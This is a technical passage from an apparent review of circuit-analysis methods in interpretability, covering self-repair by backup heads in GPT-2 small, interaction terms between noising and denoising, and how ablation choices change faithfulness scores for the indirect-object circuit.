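The indirect-object heads fit the theory unevenly. Ahmad and colleagues swapped L9H6 and L9H9 between prompts with the names exchanged and tested the ten circuit heads in the layers above. Seven had reliable negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, while the steepest among the backup heads was −0.13, for L11H2. L10H1 and L10H6, two of the heads that most resemble the name movers, barely responded, though all ten heads qualified with a different choice of baseline. The strongest evidence for constant opposition comes from a head already known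 for copy suppression, and the evidence from the backup heads is weaker.

Another 2026 paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues), shows that cancelling is common in models with nothing ablated. It measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which successive layers write (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated, −1 for opposite). In five of seven open model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. In OLMo, whose developers publish training checkpoints, this pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

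Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output, as the next layer received it, from zero to double its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the output completely, the next layer could even write in the missing direction itself, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such extreme settings never occur in normal use and that this last response may have a separate cause. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't account for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

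### What ablation rankings miss

Because of self-repair, ranking components by the damage from ablating each one alone underrates both components that have a substitute and the substitutes themselves, just as it would underrate both inputs to an OR gate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well rankings pick out the eight backup name movers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking by single ablations scored 0.603. Removing the three name movers first, then ranking the other heads by how much their importance grew, scored 0.941. This gain depended on which heads were removed, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage at similar depth gave an average of 0.40.

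A further test checked that the backup heads do some of the repair. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Also holding the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, so that they could not respond, reduced it by another 0.57. About two thirds of the original difference remained, which is consistent with the negative heads doing much of the compensating.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit research. Drawing a circuit only requires separating the important components from the rest. A few components matter far more than all others, so an ablation can understate their effect by a large fraction and still rank them near the top. The 70 per cent repair in the Chinchilla-type model fits this view, since 30 per cent of the damage stayed visible. Their argument is weaker for borderline components, and it fails where repair is nearly complete,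 as it was for the name movers. It also doesn't settle how to describe a head with a large direct effect and a total effect near zero. Such a head produces the answer in the ordinary run, although the model could still produce it without that head, and a single importance score can't express both facts.

Some behaviours may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for the components that handle whether something is alive. After removing the circuit found in each model, the study repeated the search on the remaining components, and the new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. This rules out a compact backup of the kind the search could find, but the search could have missed one spread over many components.

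Searching again after a removal only reveals backups for the part a researcher has chosen to remove. The evidence that the method of *Conditional Co-Ablation* works beyond the name movers is also weaker. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The induction heads it picked completed a circuit better than random heads on all eight other models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads on only five.

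## Interaction effects between components

A component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For example, a backup head's effect depends on whether the name movers are working. Vaidvanathan and colleagues (June 2026, revised in November) quantify this dependence for each component as its interaction effect. They show that the results of noising and denoising differ by exactly this amount, and they use the indirect-object circuit, where most heads have known roles, to find out what each method misses.

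### Deriving the interaction term

Take one component and two prompts, clean and corrupted. The component's output can come from either prompt, and so can everything else that reaches the later layers, mainly the residual stream as it stood before the component and the outputs of other heads in the same layer. That makes four possible runs. Let Y be the logit difference at the end of a run:

- Y(clean) comes from the ordinary run on the clean prompt.
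- Y(only the component clean) comes from the corrupted run with the component's clean output inserted.
- Y(all but the component clean) comes from the clean run with the component's corrupted output inserted.
- Y(corrupted) comes from the ordinary run on the corrupted prompt.

Denoising and noising each compare two of these runs:

denoising effect = Y(only the component clean) − Y(corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(all but the component clean)

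Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction term:

INT = Y(clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(all but the component clean) + Y(corrupted)

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, INT. Both effects are the gain from switching the component's output from corrupted to clean, but the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt in denoising and the clean prompt in noising. INT is positive if the component contributes more when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and negative if it contributes less.

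This follows from arithmetic and holds for any network. It matters because most circuit research ranks components by their noising effect, which includes INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the term from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect into the paths that carry it. Statisticians call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, and have long known that the two can differ.

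### AND, OR and sums

The gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to compare noising with denoising show what the sign of INT means. Inputs A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one, and C is the gate's output. Chen and colleagues add a third gate, ADDER, where C = A + B. The four runs for component A give the following results.

| Gate | Clean | Only A clean | All but A clean | Corrupted | Noising | Denoising | INT |
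|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an OR gate, B alone produces the output in the clean run, so A adds nothing there and INT is negative. With an AND gate, A has no effect unless B is also clean, so INT is positive. When the inputs add, A contributes the same amount whatever the state of B, and the two methods agree.

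Chen and colleagues search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then use the disagreement between the two searches to classify the circuit's connections. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one admits more connections, some ADDER connections are misclassified, so the team also calculates a score for how mismatched the two searches are. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for one function, and AND gates joined routes with different functions that were all needed.

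### Redundant causes

The OR gate is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Most interventions on neural networks rely on the counterfactual definition of cause that David Lewis formalized in 1973, in which an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause happens and would not have happened otherwise. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited this definition and its known failures.

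In a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock is a cause, because the bottle would still break if one of them were missing. The same thing could happen in a neural network if two neurons can each push a third close to the top of its range. Removing either neuron then changes very little, so a search that removes one at a time finds neither.

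In the related case of preemption, one cause acts first and keeps another from having its effect, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption because the name movers' activity keeps the backup heads from acting. Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination because a researcher can remove the component already found and see which others take over. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to remove, and the researcher may have to search over sets of components.

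Like Heimersheim and Nanda, he advises intervening in both directions and keeping a component if either test changes the behaviour. This identifies both inputs of an OR gate and both inputs of an AND gate. He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model, where several components are active at once and any one of them is sufficient. He expects the effects of components with similar functions to usually add up, so that single interventions can detect each component's contribution.

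A second failure comes from assuming that effects carry through a chain of components. One head may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the answer, while the first has no effect on the answer. Similarly, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim about only the two components it joins.

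### When the interaction disappears

The revised version of the paper by Vaidvanathan and colleagues proves an exact formula for the size of the interaction. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in everything that bypasses the component. Then

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output as a function of the residual stream, averaged over the area between the four runs.

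Suppose, for example, that the model's output is the square of the value in the stream. The value is 0 in the corrupted run, the clean component adds 1, and the rest of the clean run adds 2. The output is then 9 in the clean run, 1 with only the component clean, 4 with everything but the component clean, and 0 in the corrupted run, so INT is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of a square is 2, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Denoising measures an effect of 1 for the component, and noising measures 5. If the output were linear in the stream, the two effects would be equal. The same reasoning applies to the gates, because an OR gate levels off once one input is on (downward curvature) and an AND gate responds only past a threshold (upward curvature).

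The interaction is zero if the component does not change between the prompts, if nothing else changes, or if the later layers just add the two changes together. It is small if the prompts are nearly alike or the later computation is nearly linear.

The noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's 144 heads agree more when the clean and corrupted prompts are more alike. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt was the same sentence with the names swapped, and 0.509 when it had three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 0.989 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

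When the two prompts are very similar, noising and denoising agree, but both miss the heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads hardly change between the two runs.

The interaction rarely appears in some of the field's benchmarks because the models compute almost linearly. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on models built with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, because they know the correct circuit in advance. These models are piecewise linear, meaning that the inputs fall into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region. INT is zero as long as the four runs stay in the same region. A method could therefore score perfectly on these models and still give wrong results on GPT-2.

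### What each direction misses in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated both effects for every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table lists nine of the circuit's heads, with their ranks among all 144 in brackets. Ranks run from 1, for the head that helps the right answer most, to 144, for the head that hurts it most.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
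|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
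| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the heads that copy names. Patching their clean output into a corrupted run can restore much of the answer, but in a clean run other heads also supply it, and self-repair makes up for most of the loss when one head is noised. The most extreme case is L9H6, which ranks second by denoising but third from last by noising, because noising it improves the model's performance. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by denoising and between 15 and 128 by noising.

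Denoising misses the early steps because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so inserting the signal "this name is a repeat" into that run cannot help much. Even name movers that attend to the right position copy some other name from it. The early heads depend on the names and the later heads depend on the early heads, as in an AND gate, and nearly all of the early heads' measured importance is interaction.

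The two lists complement each other in the full results for the 26 circuit heads. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of them, L5H5. Of the eleven name movers and backup name movers, six are in the noising list and ten are in the denoising list. Together the lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads, along with up to 19 heads from outside the circuit. The other three circuit heads hurt the right answer in both tests, so they rank at the bottom of both lists but would stand out in a ranking by absolute size.

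These are averages, and the effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average effect.

The sign of INT is a weaker guide to a head's function than the gates suggest. L10H7 has a positive INT, as the induction heads do, but it lowers the right answer's logit in both the clean and corrupted runs. Its INT is positive only because it lowers the logit less in the clean run.

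### Removing groups of heads

Interactions also arise between components that a researcher removes together. For two components or groups, the cross-interaction is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

cross-interaction = joint effect − effect of the first − effect of the second

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. Removing one input of an OR gate doesn't change the output, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. Removing either input of an AND gate lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, which gives −1. Positive values therefore indicate that the two components overlap, and negative values indicate that they depend on each other.

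Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure the interaction between the whole circuit and the remaining heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. If the effects added up, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but it lowers it by only 3.68. The cross-interaction is −2.52 (the rounded figures give −2.51).

The negative sign means that the other heads' effect depends on the circuit. While the circuit is intact, they add 1.44 to the logit difference. Once it is removed, they lower the logit difference by 1.07, since removing them too shrinks the total drop from 4.75 to 3.68. The circuit's effect also depends on the other heads. Removing it from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but restoring it to a model with every head ablated raises the logit difference by only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24. The abstract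 of the paper's first version also claimed that interaction explains why faithfulness scores are unstable, but the revised version no longer makes that claim.

Measuring interactions between pairs of heads can show where such dependence lies. The team measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the earlier heads' output. The strongest, −0.503, was between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5.

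All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive interactions, up to 0.630 for L8H6 with L10H7. These two heads do different jobs, so the positive value must reflect something other than overlap. Copy suppression is a likely reason. Without L8H6, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress and its harm falls from 1.249 to about 0.62.

The paper's other case is a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues, who published a circuit for it in 2023, described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. MLP layer 0 has a negative one with each of the next three layers, but layers 1 and 2 have a positive one. Ablating layer 1 alone reduces performance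 by 0.374 and layer 2 alone by 0.517, while ablating both reduces it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers overlap only partially, and each still has a measurable effect alone, which is the situation Mueller thought typical.

With more than two components, every subset of two or more has its own cross-interaction, and a group's total effect is the sum of the single effects and all these interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids calculating the interactions one by one. It proves that when a researcher removes a fixed set of heads, the change in any other head's ablation effect equals the sum of all interactions linking that head to the set. For the three name movers and the 141 remaining heads, this takes 283 runs over the test prompts. The paper also proves that some measurement of this kind is necessary to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component,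 because the two can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model.

### Which backup heads gain an effect

The cross-interaction between a backup head and the three name movers is how much the head's effect grows when the name movers are removed. The head's effect in the damaged model is its ordinary noising effect plus this cross-interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the first and third columns below for all eight backup heads, and the second column is the sum of those two.

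| Head | What it does, according to Wang and colleagues | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H7 | attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
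| L11H9 | copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | favours the subject | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Of the four heads that most resemble name movers, only L10H6 behaves as the label "backup" implies. Once the name movers are gone, the other three gain practically nothing, and the largest gain is in L11H2, which normally pushes towards the wrong name but now helps. The individual interaction terms (INT) would not have predicted any of this. L10H10 has a clearly negative INT, as a redundant part would, but gains nothing, while L11H2 has an INT of 0.002 and gains the most. INT compares a fully clean model with a fully corrupted one, which differ in far more than the state of the name movers.

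The result does not contradict the original finding, because the measurements differ. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the name movers and measured direct effects, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced outputs with those from another prompt and measured total effects. A head can write more towards "Mary" without raising its total effect if a later head counteracts the increase. On the original measure, the group does compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the combined direct contribution of the eight heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed.

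The same paper's ranking by growth in ablation effects is closer to the newer method, and the eight heads again stood out as a group. The score for picking them out was 0.94 with zero ablation, 0.96 with resampling and 0.97 with mean ablation. But only four of the eight were in the ranking's top eight, and the ranking counted any change in the model's predictions, whether or not it favoured the right name. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

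## How the faithfulness score depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues reported depends on both their 26-head circuit and their ablation method, which held every other head at an average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same but changed the ablation method, and the score changed a great deal.

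### Six choices

Miller and colleagues break down an ablation test of a circuit into six choices. Among seven published studies, they found no two that matched on all six.

| Choice | Main options | The 87 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, attention heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | attention heads |
| Component type | nodes (a component's whole output), edges (what one component passes to another), full paths from input to output | nodes |
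| Replacement value | zero, random noise, a mean, the value on another prompt | mean |
| Token positions | all positions alike, or separately at the positions the circuit names | separately |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt a clean run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

The last two choices together give four tests. In a clean run, noising the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and noising everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not.

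Researchers measure faithfulness either by restoring the clean outputs of the circuit's heads in a corrupted run or by noising everything outside the circuit, but the two methods are not equivalent. When the heads are restored, their clean outputs also reach heads outside the circuit, which can pass the information on. Noising prevents this, so only the circuit can carry the information.

### Nodes and edges

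Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular connections, but they ablated whole heads in the 87 per cent test. Node ablation replaces a head's output for every later component that reads it, while edge ablation replaces it for only one of those components.

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and only C writes to the output. A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B copies A, and C adds A and B, so the full model outputs 2 on the clean prompt. A researcher proposes the circuit A → B → C and overlooks the direct connection from A to C. A node test ablates only heads outside the circuit. There are none, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. An edge test ablates the overlooked connection, so C receives 0 from A and 1 from B. It outputs 1 instead of 2, and the circuit scores 50 per cent.

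An overlooked connection can also raise the score. If C computes 2B − A, the full model outputs 1. The node test still gives 100 per cent, but in the edge test C computes 2 − 0 and the circuit scores 200 per cent, because the missing connection normally subtracts 1 from the output. The node test can't detect either error because it leaves every connection among the chosen heads intact.

### Testing the indirect-object circuit again

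Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with means or with values from other prompts, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent. Others gave scores below 0, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the wrong name.

Edge ablation gave much higher scores than node ablation. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score.

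Ablating edges at the positions the circuit specifies is the combination closest to the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100 per cent. A circuit that scores above 100 per cent is also unfaithful. As in the example with 2B − A, the connections that the circuit omits must on balance push the model away from the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a circuit that overshoots, with a score of 3.48, where 1 would match the model. That circuit processes one type of sentence in a small Pythia model.

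Seemingly minor details of the method also affect the score. When John is the giver, sentences that begin "When John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "When Mary and John". The score rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the average that replaces each head's output. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and a mean over so few may still carry traces of the particular names in them.

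The order of averaging makes a difference too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Another method is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Take two invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 86% or 175% |

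Dividing the averages gives 3 / 3.5, or 86 per cent, while averaging the percentages gives 175 per cent. Both calculations are valid, but dividing the averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers one name. Averaging the percentages counts every prompt equally, so a prompt on which the model is almost undecided can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, that prompt alone scores 30,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and their scores were much higher when they averaged percentages.

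The invented circuit scores 86 per cent even though it does not come close to matching the model on either prompt. The real scores also varied between prompts. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

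Two other published circuits were about as sensitive. One, which completes parameter names in Python function documentation, scored much better with mean edge ablation than with resample edge ablation. Its scores fell when the test left heads intact only at the positions included in the circuit, which suggests that relevant computation also happens at other positions.

The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport, so resampling supplied a specific wrong answer and the circuit's accuracy was 0. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33 per cent, which is chance. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the original study of the sports circuit, which aimed to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit.

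### How the ablation helps to define the task

The most suitable circuit can also depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny model compiled by Tracr, so they knew its program in advance. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The program uses only the input, one MLP layer, one attention head and the output. The head uses its direct connection from the input only to get the position of each letter. The third position is the same in every string, so resampling this connection from another string removes no information the head uses. Zero ablation deletes the position and breaks the computation. The connection therefore belongs to the true circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

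This had already led to a misleading comparison. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC in 2023, tested it and two other algorithms on compiled models. They defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but all three algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the connections needed under resampling and adapted the two node-based algorithms to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

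Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. In the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must include the parts that work this out to pass the test. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The corrupted prompt also defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a corrupted prompt that swaps one name for a random one. The task then becomes preferring the right name to a random name, which is easier than producing the right name outright.

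### Whether fixing the question rescues the 87 per cent

This conclusion allows a reasonable defence of faithfulness scores. If each ablation corresponds to a different question, the scores can differ without contradicting each other, and each is meaningful once the researcher has specified the question.

How a circuit is defined determines some of the ablation choices. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined by its edges needs to be tested by ablating edges, and that one defined at particular positions needs to be tested at those positions. They see no clearly correct option for most of the other choices.

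By this rule, the indirect-object circuit should be evaluated with the test on which its median score was well over 100 per cent, not the one that gave 87 per cent. The 87 per cent score supports a narrower claim about which heads matter, but not the particular connections in the circuit diagram. When the other heads are held at their three-name averages, these 26 heads keep most of the model's preference for the right name, provided that all the connections among them and all the MLP layers stay intact.

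The circuit does better when judged only on which name it chooses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a set of 963 edges and replaced the other edges with values from other prompts. The circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99 per cent of new prompts. This is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient to pick a name under resampling, but the test is lenient. GPT-2 small almost never picks the wrong name, so a circuit that always chose correctly would score about as well without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. The prompts also used only one of the two name orders.

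Geng and colleagues then tested whether a faithfulness score can at least pick the better of two circuits. They altered the published circuit by swapping some of its edges for others, keeping every version the same size. They counted a circuit as better if, under resampling, it agreed with the model's answers more often on held-out prompts. The faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's whole probability distribution matched the model's on a separate set of prompts.

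With resampling in both measurements, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of comparisons between the published circuit and an altered one. The average loss from choosing circuits by the score was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300. With mean ablation, the score was wrong in 33.9 per cent of comparisons, and the average loss was 6.6 points. Because resampling defines the better circuit here, the errors under mean ablation are disagreements between the two methods. They show that the choice of replacement value can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful, even when both have the same number of edges.

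Matching the ablations doesn't remove every error. Under resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, although the average losses were at most two points. The circuits came from four automatic search methods and covered four tasks in trained language models. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to "context distortion", in which the circuit's components compute on altered inputs because the researcher has replaced everything around them.

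To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals to the excluded edges. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed alone. The experiment therefore shows that the altered surroundings contribute to the errors, but it does not provide a better score.

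Some findings depend little on the choice of ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the search for backup name movers works about equally well whether the replacement is zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. By contrast, ranking heads by single ablations scores from 0.603 to 0.753, depending on the replacement.

### Attempts at a standard

Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had largely not standardized their circuit metrics. They proposed MIB as a common basis, with fixed tasks, models and corrupted prompts. In this benchmark everything outside the circuit takes its value from the paired corrupted prompt, and the score is

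faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the logit difference with every component ablated. Subtracting it changes the scale. If the fully ablated model had a logit difference of −1, the 3.10 and 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the circuit and the model would give 4.10 / 4.56, or 90 per cent. If it were +1, they would give 82 per cent.

MIB calculates this score for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, so the CPR suits a search for components that help the behaviour, while the CMD suits an attempt to explain everything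 the model does. Earlier work had often mixed these two aims.

A benchmark of this kind still favours methods whose ablation resembles the one used in its test. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of patching each edge, had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with mean activations. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected attribution patching to do better with corrupted prompts, because searching with them is closer to the test.

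Researchers have adopted MIB in part. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses both summaries but also measures the effect of removing the circuit, since a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit.

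*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation because activation patching made good scores much easier to get but gave less satisfying circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces edges with their values on a corrupted prompt. It also tests some of its circuits under mean ablation, where two circuits for the Python task, in different models, score 0.00 and a third scores 0.92.

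The choice between nodes and edges is also unsettled. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words from five Pythia models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when their test kept every outgoing edge of a circuit's components than when it kept only the edges the search had selected. For the indirect-object circuit, restricting the test to the selected edges had raised the score, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Makou and colleagues define a circuit relative to the method that finds it.

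Another response is to report several scores. The software library CircuitKIT (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) runs six kinds of check on a circuit and gives results for several ablation methods. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported score as an average over a population of interventions, and the researcher has to declare that population. For the 87 per cent score, the declaration would include the three-name sentences, the separate mean for each template and position, and the decision to ablate whole heads.

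## Whether the circuit holds on other prompts and samples

Wang and colleagues found their circuit on sentences from 15 templates and tested it on more sentences of the same kind. The score shows that the 26 heads match the model's behavior on those sentences. A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object should also match the model on sentences with a different structure. If the circuit reflects the model more than the sample, a new search on new sentences should find much the same heads and connections.

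### Sentences in which both names repeat

The three-step algorithm outputs the name that doesn't repeat, so it can't answer when both names repeat. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) built such sentences by inserting "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to". A longer version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times. The right answer is still "Mary". The team ran 200 prompts of each type through the full model and the unchanged circuit.

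| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeats (original) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary and John each appear twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model does worse on the new sentences but still gives the right name a higher probability. A logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". A circuit that followed the stated algorithm should fail on both new types, yet this one does almost as well as before. Wang and colleagues had tested similar sentences on the full model and seen its performance drop, but they had not tested them on the circuit.

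### How the knockout gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it. They mean-ablate each head at every position where it isn't part of the circuit. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original sentences. On the new sentences, this has the following effect:

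1. In the full model, these heads signal a repeated name at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The knockout replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which erases the signal that Mary is a repeat.
3. The signal at the second "John" survives, because that position belongs to the circuit.
4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive evidence against John only. They turn the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

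The team calls this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, L8H6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". L3H0, L5H5 and L5H9 shift towards "John" in the same way. L7H3 and L7H9 mostly attend to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still does fairly well.

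The restriction does no harm on the original sentences, which have no second "Mary" to silence. But the list of positions already encodes which name repeats. Testing a circuit at the positions it specifies, as Miller and colleagues recommend, makes the test match the hypothesis, but on the original sentences it can't reveal that the circuit's performance depends partly on information supplied by the positions.

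### The same heads with more connections

The team repeated the path patching search on the new sentences to find out how the full model handles them. They also restored the paths that the knockout had removed, one source position at a time. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads brought the circuit closest to the model. This added ten edges to the original 110, and sentences with a third "Mary" needed ten more.

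The extra edges make the circuit worse at the task but closer to the model in behavior. They carry the signal that Mary is repeated, so the S-inhibition heads also steer the name movers away from the right answer. When each name appeared twice, the extra edges lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, and the resulting faithfulness was 0.765. When Mary appeared three times, they lowered the logit difference from 3.174 to 0.974, and the resulting faithfulness was 0.778.

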